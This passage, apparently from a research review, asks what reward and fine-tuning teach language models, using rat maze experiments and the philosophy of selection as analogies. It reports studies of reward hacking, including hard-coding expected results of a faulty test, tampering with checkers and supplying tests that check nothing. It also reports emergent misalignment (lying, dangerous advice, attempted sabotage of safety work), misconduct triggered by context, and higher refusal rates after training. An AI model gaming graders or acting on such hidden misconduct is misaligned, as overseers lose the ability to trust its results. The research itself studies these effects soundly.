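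Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn either to make a turn or to head for a place, but that heading for a place is simpler for them. Each group could earn food in only one way, so the result shows which lesson rats find easier, but not what a rat learns when the turn and the place both lead to the same food. The `is_prime` case has the same ambiguity, because one answer fits both a tactic and a strategy.

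Blodgett and McCutchan (1948) always released their rats from the same arm and put the food in the same place, in a plain room with a single landmark, a reflecting disc ten inches across. Then they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that had used the disc to find the food would now go to the opposite arm, while a rat that had learned a turn would repeat it. Most of the rats repeated the turn. A weakness of this design, as Jarid Goodman points out, is that a rat may have learned to run towards the disc, which would also be a habit. Later researchers put many objects around the maze, left them in place and moved the rat's starting point. A rat that starts in the north and finds food in the west arm has always turned right. When it starts from the south, another right turn takes it east, and it has to turn left to reach the west arm.

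Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine...*, combined this probe with brain injections. Their rats ran four trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start and to the same baited arm. On days 8 and 16, each rat had one probe trial from the opposite start. Three minutes before each probe, the researchers injected either saline or a 2% lidocaine solution into both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus for some rats and the caudate nucleus for others. Lidocaine is an anaesthetic that temporarily stops nerve cells from working.

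| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The saline rats switched from returning to the same place to making the same turn, although the task, the food and the baited arm stayed the same. Even on day 16, when habit would normally have determined their choice, the rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the old place, so they evidently still knew where the food had been. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place without producing a preference for the turn, which suggests that the habit was not yet strong enough to determine their choice.

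Chang and Gold (2003), whose experiment Whyte also describes, tested six rats after every 20 trials. Five chose the place on the first probe, but the trend favoured the turn on all four later probes. Rats don't always shift from place to turn, however. According to Jarid Goodman, rats in water mazes often show no initial preference, or start with the turn and later switch to the place. He also cites evidence that only male rats shift from place to turn in the ordinary maze.

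Day 16 gives mechanists a good argument. Someone who saw only the saline rats would have concluded that they had learned a turn, and would have missed what silencing the caudate nucleus revealed. A 1999 experiment strengthens the argument. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes injecting glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another, after some of the early training sessions. On both probes, rats injected in the hippocampus mostly chose the place, and those injected in the caudate nucleus mostly chose the turn. All of them had earned the same food by running to the same arm. What they learned depended on the state of the brain while it stored the experience, much as the strength of a grader feature distinguished the two small models with identical behaviour.

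The same experiments also give pluralists some support. Psychologists had the descriptions "turn" and "place", and a way to test them, decades before Packard and McGaugh tied them to brain regions. Without the probe, the injections would have been very hard to interpret, since a turn and a place lead to the same arm from the usual start. Behaviour alone can also reveal that a rat has learned both. In *Place versus response learning revisited*, researchers trained rats on a radial maze, which has arms leading out from a centre, so that place and turn both led to the food. When they rearranged the maze to test each separately, the well-trained rats did well on both. Outside conditions also predict a good deal about which one a rat will use. Rats favour a place when the maze is surrounded by many landmarks, and they use a turn more often after restraint or the smell of a predator. In 1957 the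 psychologist Frank Restle concluded from results of this kind that no rat is by nature a place learner or a turn learner.

On day 16, "the rat has learned a turn" and "the rat has learned a place" were both true. As predictions of its next choice from the opposite start, they conflicted, and only the turn was right for an undisturbed rat. Philosophers say packing material masks a glass's fragility without removing it, and the habit similarly masked the rat's knowledge of the place. Pluralists should use this idea sparingly, because anyone can rescue a failed description by claiming that something masked it. Packard and McGaugh supported the claim in this case by suppressing the habit and showing what the rat did without it.

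### When a probe leaves two descriptions standing

Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews (1949) noticed that what the rats in Tolman's place group had learned could also be described as running in a fixed direction. The maze never moved, so these rats had always run both to the same place and in the same direction, for example west. Starting a rat from the opposite side doesn't separate the two descriptions, because a rat that heads west from the south ends up in the same arm as a rat that heads for the food. The "place learners" of later experiments may therefore have learned a direction.

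Moving the whole maze sideways does separate them. Suppose a rat learned to find food in the west arm, and the experimenter shifts the maze so far west that its east arm now ends where the west arm used to end:

| What the rat learned | Opposite start, maze not moved | Usual start, maze moved sideways |
|---|---|---|
| A turn | East arm | West arm |
| A direction | West arm | West arm |
| A place | West arm | East arm |

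Neither probe distinguishes all three descriptions, but no two rows of the table are the same, so the two probes together do.

Blodgett and his colleagues moved a maze between trials so that only certain kinds of learning would help. Rats that could rely only on place made the most errors. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008) looked for the same effect in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, using a round pool where rats swim to a platform hidden just under the surface. Most researchers had taken this task as a measure of place learning. After 60, 120, 180 and 240 training trials, Hamilton and colleagues removed the platform and shifted the pool by 75 cm, half its width, so that the platform's old position in the room was in the opposite part of the pool. On every probe, all eight rats swam first to where the platform had been relative to the pool, not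 to its old spot in the room. Rats showed a modest preference for the old spot in the room only when the researchers filled the pool to the brim, which left almost no visible wall.

"Place" had successfully predicted rats' choices for decades, but in tests that could not distinguish it from "direction". When a description passes a test, the result is evidence only against alternatives that predicted something different. If a model special-cases in a dozen new coding tasks, that is evidence against "it learned these exact tokens" but not against "it satisfies graders", which also predicts special-casing.

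### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute, mainly about what natural selection favoured in the past. A frog snaps at small dark things that move. In a pond most of these are flies, which are food. Selection may have favoured the snapping because it caught flies, because it caught food or because it hit small dark moving things, and in the frog's ancestors all of these usually happened together. In a laboratory they don't always, since frogs also snap at pellets and ignore flies that keep still. Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't favour one of the descriptions over the others, because they all apply to the same successful snaps.

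Elliott Sober drew a distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that seems to help. He describes a toy that contains balls of several sizes and a series of sieves. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because size, not colour, caused them to fall through. Similarly, if a coding grader only runs tests, and the tests are accurate, training produces selection of correct programs but selection for passing the tests. A faulty test separates these two properties, as a small red ball would separate size from colour, and the grader goes on rewarding programs that pass.

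Some philosophers then used Sober's distinction to choose a single correct description of what the frog's snapping is for. Karen Neander (1995), in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning*, shows why this is difficult. In her example, a mutation in antelopes alters their haemoglobin, which raises their oxygen uptake, which lets them live on higher ground. Selection favoured the mutation for all of these effects. Neander still thinks that a biologist describing what one component does should name the effect most specific to it. For the part of the frog's visual system that triggers the snap, that effect is detecting small dark moving things.

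Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, accept using the distinction to set aside side effects, such as the colour of the balls, but object to using it to choose between complementary descriptions of a function. A frog gets food by catching flies, and it catches flies by snapping at small dark moving things, so a biologist who accepts one of these descriptions need not reject the others. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, likewise allow that selection favoured an adaptation for an "effect or effects".

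The `is_prime` answer has a similar chain. Writing the line about 7 made the model's code agree with the faulty test, and that agreement satisfied the grader, which earned the reward. Goode and Griffiths' point therefore supports pluralism about why the answer scored well, because the token, tactic and strategy descriptions each describe a link in the chain. It doesn't support the disposition description in this way, because the grader scored the code and had no access to any willingness to cheat. If the model had such a trait, it may have helped produce the code, but that needs separate evidence.

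The frog also shows how little we can predict from the chain. "Catches food" correctly explains why snapping was useful, but anyone who used it to predict the frog's response to a pellet would be wrong. Similarly, "satisfied the grader" can explain why an answer earned its reward even if the model never games any other grader. Sterelny and Griffiths count the human appendix as an adaptation because it once housed bacteria that digest cellulose, although it no longer improves anyone's fitness. A habit of special-casing can likewise persist after release, when nobody is scoring the code.

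The analogy between natural selection and reward fails in three ways. First, biologists can't rerun the frog's evolution with the flies and the dark specks separated, but a developer can delete the line about 7, run the grader again and watch the code fail. It is therefore much easier to establish what the grader responded to than what selection favoured in frogs. Second, natural selection makes existing variants more common, whereas a policy-gradient step alters the weights of a single network and can strengthen a connection that contributed nothing to the rewarded answer. Third, many philosophers use selection history to define malfunction, so that a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. By that standard, which no developer would accept, a model trained on faulty tests would be malfunctioning whenever it wrote a correct function.

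### What each description predicts

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the `is_prime` request until it nearly always special-cases the number 7, and now wants to know what else has changed. The developer gives four probes to the model from before training and to the trained model. The probes are the same request in different words, a new coding task with a faulty test, an essay or other non-coding task whose grader is easy to game, and an ungraded conversation about honesty. The model has changed on a graded task if more of its answers pass the check without doing what the request asks, and in the conversation if it excuses or plays down cheating more often.

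A mechanistic description makes predictions only if it is specific. The one considered here is that training strengthened one circuit, which finds expected results in visible test code and copies them into the answer, and changed nothing else that affects the output.

| Description | Same task reworded | New coding task with a faulty test | Non-coding task with a gameable grader | Ungraded conversation about honesty |
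|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Tactic | Predicts change | Predicts change | Silent | Silent |
| Strategy | Predicts change | Predicts change | Predicts change | Silent |
| Disposition | Predicts change | Predicts change | Predicts change | Predicts change |
| Mechanistic (the circuit above) | Predicts change | Predicts change | Predicts none | Predicts none |

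Each of the four probes either shows a change or doesn't, so there are 16 possible patterns of results. The token description is compatible with all 16, the tactic description with four and the strategy description with two. The disposition and circuit descriptions are each compatible with only one pattern, and the two patterns are different. A broader description is more useful if it is true, but more of the possible results would show it to be false.

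A description that makes no prediction about a case is easily confused with one that predicts no change. The tactic description, "Special-casing became more likely in coding tasks", covers only coding tasks, so it remains true whatever the essays show. A pluralist can therefore accept it together with either the strategy description or the circuit description. But those two contradict each other about essays, so at least one of them is false, even if pluralism is right.

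Adding the word "only" to a description makes it predict something about cases it otherwise leaves open. Someone who says the model only learned to special-case means that it learned the tactic and nothing broader. This changes both "silent" entries in the tactic row to "predicts none", which contradicts the strategy description. Many disputes that seem to be about the right level of description are probably about an unstated "only", and the essay task can settle those even if the two sides don't agree on what levels are.

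If the first two probes show a change and the others don't, the token, tactic and circuit descriptions all fit the results, and the strategy and disposition descriptions are false. If the essays change as well, the strategy description fits and the circuit description is false. The circuit might still exist, but training must have altered something else too. If the essays change but behaviour on the new coding task doesn't, every description in the table except the token description is wrong, and the developer needs a new one.

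The developer should also probe a copy of the model trained on the same task but with accurate tests, because any further training may shift behaviour a little. If the model cheats in the new coding task by editing the test file, that supports the strategy description but not the tactic description. A prediction of no change is hard to confirm. Finding no gamed essays among 100 rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%.

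The entry for disposition and conversation is the least secure in the table, because people who cheat often speak well of honesty and a model might do the same. A defender of the disposition description could narrow the trait to "willing to cheat when a grader can be fooled", which implies nothing about conversation. The disposition row would then be identical to the strategy row, so no probe in the table could distinguish the two descriptions. The defender would have to name a situation without a grader in which the trait would show.

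The prediction in the mechanistic row depends entirely on which mechanism training strengthened. If it strengthened a circuit that responds to graders of every kind, we would expect the essays to change. A list of the weight changes alone would give no usable prediction until someone ran the new model on the probes, and running the probes is the behavioural test itself.

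## Training experiments on how far a reward's effect spreads

An ungraded conversation can help show whether training has changed a model's habits or its character. A model that has only learned to special-case tests should talk about honesty as it did before, but one that has become more willing to cheat may not. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which they train a model on one narrow kind of act and then test it on something unrelated.

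Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce answers that developers supply, instead of rewards. Each supplied answer changes the weights as a rewarded answer with an advantage of 1 would, so the effect spreads to other contexts in the same way. But supervised fine-tuning can teach an act that the model would never have tried, while reinforcement learning works only with answers the model produces itself. A supervised experiment can therefore show that learning one act may change much else, but showing that a reward does this requires an experiment with rewards.

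### The persona forecasting rule

A language model has to predict how different people talk in order to predict the next word of a speech, a story or an online argument. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that the model can simulate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that later training picks out and refines one persona, the Assistant, which then answers users. They therefore expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that output in response to that input.

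Under this rule, the predicted change in disposition depends on what the user asked for. Code with a security hole suggests malice or incompetence if the user wanted working software, but not if the user asked for a faulty example to study.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, on which each training example works as evidence about who is speaking. They think it is somewhat too strong for the experimental results, but it allows a calculation. By Bayes' rule, the weight that the model gives to character $c$ after learning to answer $x$ with $y$ is

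$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose there are three possible Assistants, and the training example is the `is_prime` answer with the line about 7. The starting weights and probabilities are invented.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing the line unasked | Weight after | Chance if told to pass the tests at any cost | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
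| Honest programmer | 90% | 2% | 23% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleases graders, otherwise honest | 9% | 60% | 69% | 90% | 9% |
| Cheats in general | 1% | 60% | 8% | 90% | 1% |

One unrequested hack makes the general cheat about eight times as likely. If the prompt asked for the hack, the probabilities don't change, because all three characters would have obeyed. A second unrequested hack reduces the honest programmer's probability to 1%. The ratio between the other two characters stays at nine to one however many hacks follow, because both write the hack equally often. On these assumptions, a model trained on hacks would satisfy graders almost everywhere but show a general willingness to cheat only about one time in ten.

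If training examples affect a model because they are evidence about the Assistant, other kinds of evidence should have similar effects. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested this by training models on invented documents that described Anthropic's Claude as a frequent reward hacker but contained no examples of hacking. On tasks with an incentive to hack, a small Claude model's hacking rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Documents that described Claude as never hacking lowered it to 2.9%. One of the larger models did not hack more after training on the documents that described Claude as a hacker, and the researchers don't know why. More realistic training afterwards removed the most harmful effects, such as overwriting the tests, and left only weak traces of the others.

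### From insecure code to general misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for the persona account. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to write code with security holes without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a model trained this way went on to praise Nazis, lie in answer to factual questions and give dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

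Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither produced broad misconduct in their tests, so neither training on code in general nor the insecure lines alone can explain the result.

The token and tactic descriptions of this training are true, but they don't cover how the model behaves in conversation. The claim that the model learned *only* to write insecure code is false. If narrow training simply damaged a model's good behaviour, that could explain the Nazis and the bad medical advice, but not another case that Marks and colleagues cite, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names are harmless, but they suggest a nineteenth-century speaker, who would give the old number of states.

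A third case is harder to predict with the rule. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 by supervised fine-tuning to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned in unrelated conversations, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the odd answers. The result could fit a contrarian character who likes both bad music and shocking remarks, but few people would have named that character in advance. The rule's forecasts are only as good as the user's guess about what an answer implies, and that guess may differ from what the model infers.

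None of these cases involved a reward, but one that Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 did. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, models first learned about reward hacks from text and were then trained with reinforcement learning in environments they could hack. They learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

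The timing suggests that one change caused both the hacking and the sabotage, though two separate changes can also coincide. Better evidence is that the wider misconduct decreased when the researchers altered the training prompts to present hacking as acceptable. The meaning of the hack evidently mattered, as the persona rule predicts.

Learning about hacks beforehand may also have mattered. Hu and colleagues gave models that had read the documents about Claude supervised training that left very little sign of reward-seeking. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more, but those that had read that Claude hacks also reasoned about reward far more often. So models that looked similar before reinforcement learning learned different things from the same rewards, as did the two small models with different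 grader features.

*Countdown-Code* describes an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks it. Open models learned to tamper when only 1% of the examples in supervised training were hacks. Later reinforcement learning amplified the hacking and spread it beyond the original kind of task. A description of the model's strategy is enough to predict this spread, because hacking in new kinds of task doesn't require a change in how the model behaves outside tasks.

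### The same answers under a changed prompt

The most direct test of the persona rule is to change the training prompts while keeping the answers the same. Two groups published such tests in October 2025. Both used supervised fine-tuning and called the method inoculation prompting. The researchers add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they test the model.

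Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

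The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts in three training sets (insecure code, reward hacks and the odd tastes). In all three cases, the models still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved far less in unrelated conversations. For insecure code, a specific prompt that mentioned subtle errors also worked. A placebo prompt that resembled it without mentioning errors didn't help, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

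Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran an experiment much closer to the `is_prime` case. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on solutions that hard-coded the expected result of a visible test. When the training prompt was neutral, the model learned to hack. When the training prompt told it to write code that would pass only the given test, it hacked less and wrote more correct solutions. Two of the four instructions made it better at programming than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts doesn't alone explain the effect.

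But small changes of wording could matter. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user's answer to a math problem was always right, which taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked badly. It is hard to see what difference in character would separate these two sentences.

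Wichers and colleagues expected instructions to inoculate better if they drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The two were correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. They couldn't test this in the fifth, the hard-coding experiment, because none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model hack. Inoculation still worked there, perhaps because the instructions made hacks more probable but not frequent enough to appear in samples.

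These results fit the persona rule, but the small model from the mechanistic argument also reproduces them, without any characters. It has one feature for a wrong test and one for a grader, and hacks half the time at first. Add a third feature for a prompt that asks for a hack, with a starting weight of 2.2, so that the model hacks 90% of the time when the prompt is present. The gradient is proportional to $1-p$, the probability that the model would *not* have hacked. One hack with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1 then has these effects:

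| Prompt during training | Rise in each active weight | Hacking rate afterwards without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0.50 | 73% |
| Asks for a hack (starting weight 2.2) | 0.10 | 55% |
| Irrelevant sentence (starting weight 0) | 0.50 | 73% |

When the model is asked to hack, the hack is already likely, so training on it teaches the model less. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Inoculation is therefore better evidence for the persona rule's forecast than for the claim that a change of character causes the result.

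Later experiments by Dubiński and colleagues help distinguish between the two explanations. In supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona, inoculation removed misconduct from ordinary conversations. But the inoculation prompt brought the misconduct back, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. If the training prompt had simply cleared the Assistant of bad intent, a harmless prompt shouldn't have had this effect. The result makes more sense if training also linked the misconduct to wording that the prompts share. The prompts had a weaker effect when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, but the effect didn't disappear.

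### Honest answers that led to more hacking

An experiment from August 2025 did the reverse of inoculation. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one faulty test, like the `is_prime` request, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case a wrong one. It hacked 28% of the time. To keep only honest solutions, the researchers sampled up to ten answers per problem, removed the hacks that another language model detected, and searched the remaining answers by hand, where they found two or three more. This left 146 examples.

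Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples under an ordinary prompt, without the encouragement to hack. This was supervised training, though choosing examples by their outcome resembles rewarding honest answers. The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers used the same prompt to generate the answers and to train the model, hacking fell, as one would expect after training on honest work.

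The examples included the model's reasoning as well as its final code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In some traces, it considered a workaround for the faulty test before writing a correct function. The researchers concluded that training had strengthened reasoning about hacks along with the honest code.

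Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that don't visibly express it. This may occur mainly between models that share a starting point, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less than before but still more than copies given standard training. The effect therefore isn't purely subliminal, although subliminal learning may have contributed to the larger rise in GPT-4o-mini.

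A plausible explanation for the opposite results in different models is that the examples bring every model to a similar hacking rate, which is higher than where some models started and lower than where others did. The hacking rate is the share of tasks in which a model considers hacking, multiplied by the share of those in which it goes ahead. To use invented figures, if the examples taught every model to consider hacking in half its tasks and to go ahead in a fifth of those, every model would end up with a rate of 10%. A model that used to consider hacking in 10% of tasks and went ahead in half of those would rise from 5% to 10%. A model that used to consider it in 90% of tasks and went ahead in 60% of those would fall from 54% to 10%.

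The researchers did not report a control trained on the code without the reasoning, though one would show directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

Turner had suggested beforehand that a model could learn bad behaviour from correctly labelled outcomes, and he takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens computations, though he says his prediction was not precise. However, the result is evidence about written reasoning, not about the hidden computations behind it.

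Describing only the final answers ("the model learned to write honest code") led to the wrong prediction. A complete description of the tokens included the reasoning but yielded no prediction about new problems. The persona rule is ambiguous here. A character who thinks, unprompted, about passing wrong tests seems like a potential cheat, but then writing honest code makes the character seem trustworthy, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

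### Rewards for good conduct in one field

If training on bad behaviour can change a model's character, training on good behaviour should be able to as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, including honesty about uncertainty, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded answers that showed the intended trait. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was the usual tasks. They also trained a comparison model on the usual tasks alone, using the same amount of computation.

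The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations from other sources, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and performance fell significantly on three. On the 16 evaluations that drew on real users' conversations, the model did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. So part of the improvement carried over to ordinary use, though perhaps less than the full set suggests.

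A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the added 5% of training included no reward for honest code. We could predict this change by describing what the model learned as a disposition, but not by describing it as a tactic for giving good medical answers. The gain on a general test of misalignment, however, could have been due to chance.

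Of these experiments, one control isolates the effect of the reward most directly. It kept the conversations from the fifteen-trait dataset but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone therefore can't explain the gains.

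The trained model also refused more requests (23.9% on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%), and refusing can make a model look safer. But when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

These results don't prove that one underlying character changed. The graders scored answers against descriptions of traits, so the training already rewarded something more general than one line of code. The model trained on all fields also improved by 7.1 points on a difficult programming benchmark, which honesty alone wouldn't explain. Perhaps it learned a strategy such as checking its claims before stating them, which helps with code, medicine and honesty alike.

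Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured how far good behaviour forms a single pattern. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was 0.107, which is low but higher than chance. One shared factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. By Dennett's test there is some pattern here, because calling a model "well aligned" slightly shortens the description of its results. But someone who knew only the model's overall level of alignment would still have to list most of its results separately.

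### How context limits the spread

Dispositions can also depend heavily on the situation. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

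A trivial cue can bring out the misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, so a developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that nothing had spread. When the prompt told the model to put its answer into a template for a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same template, it was 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations didn't remove the effect.

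Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear in some contexts and not in others. That seems a fair description, but it weakens the forecasting rule, because before training one could have forecast either "becomes malicious" or "becomes malicious near fish" from the poisoned recipes, much as "green" and "grue" both fitted the emeralds. The safe recipes favoured the narrower forecast. It is less obvious why the model extended "fish" to fishing trips and shipping but not to food in general.

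Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to predict how far a behaviour will spread. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas, which particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should affect behaviour in all contexts, while training under a prompt that evokes a more distant persona should have only local effects.

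They measured the narrowness of what a model learned under a training prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ as

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}})=B(s_{\text{tr}})-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}B(s)$$

where $B(s)$ is the rate of the behaviour, or a score for it, under prompt $s$ after training, and $S$ contains the other prompts, apart from any that ask for the behaviour. If a model hacks 60% of the time under its training prompt and 10% under the others, its narrowness is 50 points. To measure distance, they averaged the network's internal activity over thousands of passages of web text, once with each prompt and once with the default, before any of the training.

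They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach two models four behaviours, each under 15 different prompts, which gave 120 trained models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and hacking tests. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts spread less. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama.

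Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance deliberately. They trained a model to respond to web text the same way under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to hack under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, so the hacking spread almost completely to other prompts. Bringing two unrelated prompts closer together had no consistent effect.

This is good evidence that distance matters, but the word "persona" adds an interpretation. Tomihari's expression for the side effects of training already implies that an update spreads further between contexts that the network treats as similar. Distance between prompts could measure that similarity even if it has nothing to do with character.

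The supervised experiments also show that the same examples can teach a general or a narrow behaviour, and that ordinary training led to the general one. Qwen3-4B, trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", hacked tests 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% of the time under others. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour, it hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt but only 10.7% under the others. Tan and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models may generalise broadly because the general solution is more stable. If so, broad spread may owe as much to which solutions training finds easily as to what an act implies about character.

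Rewards produced broad spread too. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a flaw. The model could supply its own test function, and one that checked nothing earned the full reward. The prompt described the model as a programmer. The table gives the share of answers in which the model used this trick with an incorrect solution:

| Prompt at test time | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with inoculation |
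|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0% | 49.8% | 42.7% |
| Default | 0% | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| Helpful assistant | 0% | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| Forbids hacking | 0% | 53.6% | 39.1% |

An explicit ban made no visible difference. Inoculation helped much less than in the supervised experiments, and its results varied widely between runs. A penalty for changing the default behaviour cut hacking to 0.2% or less under every prompt. That doesn't confirm the theory of two kinds of persona, because, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, the penalty may have kept the model from trying the trick often enough for the reward to strengthen it.

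These tests varied the prompt but kept the same kind of task, so the tactic description ("writes a test function that checks nothing") predicts the spread as well as any persona description does. OpenAI saw a milder case of this spread in its own products. Zhao and colleagues report that the company had rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a nerdy persona, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

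### Stronger reinforcement learning

None of this evidence shows whether the persona rule will hold under much heavier reinforcement learning. Critics argue that it won't. If training only chose among characters learned from text, a model's written reasoning should keep sounding like a person's. But under strong reward pressure, the reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. The critics conclude that reinforcement learning can build strategies no human character would have, and that this is hard to see after weak training because the results still look like a more careful or more polite Assistant.

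Marks and colleagues accept part of the argument. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go through rewards alone, with no characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behaviour from nothing. They expect more opportunities for this as later training scales up. But their impression, based on experience rather than measurement, is that the persona model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

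Unreadable reasoning is evidence that training has produced something other than human-like speech, but it doesn't show that traits no longer predict what the model does. To test that, researchers would need to record the persona rule's predictions at several stages of a long training run and check whether they get worse. How far developers can trust the rule depends partly on whether personas could ever give a complete account of a model.

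### Which forecasts came before the results

Much of the support for the persona rule comes from explaining experiments after they were done, which is weaker evidence than forecasting their results. Marks and colleagues drew on older ideas about simulated characters, but they published the rule in February 2026, after the work on emergent misalignment, Anthropic's study and both inoculation papers had appeared.

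| Result | Training | Description that fits | Forecast in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code leads to misconduct in conversation | Supervised | Disposition | No, the result came as a surprise |
| Asking for the act limits its spread | Supervised | Disposition that depends on the request, or a smaller update | Yes, Wichers and colleagues expected it |
| Honest code with reasoning about tests leads to more hacking | Supervised | Tactic that includes the reasoning | Loosely, by Turner |
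| Rewards for good medical conversations reduce hacking in code | Reinforcement | Disposition, or a broad strategy | Yes, as the hypothesis under test |
| Hacking persists under a prompt that forbids it | Reinforcement | Tactic | Partly, since Anthropic had seen it before |
| Behaviour spreads less from prompts far from the default | Supervised | Similarity inside the network | Yes, from measurements before training |

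The health experiment is the best example of a disposition description correctly predicting a result in advance. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour depends on broad traits, and their control linked the result to the reward. The most exact forecasts of how far a behaviour would spread came from distances between prompts that Zhao and colleagues measured inside the network. No one could have made those forecasts in the same way from the models' earlier behaviour alone.

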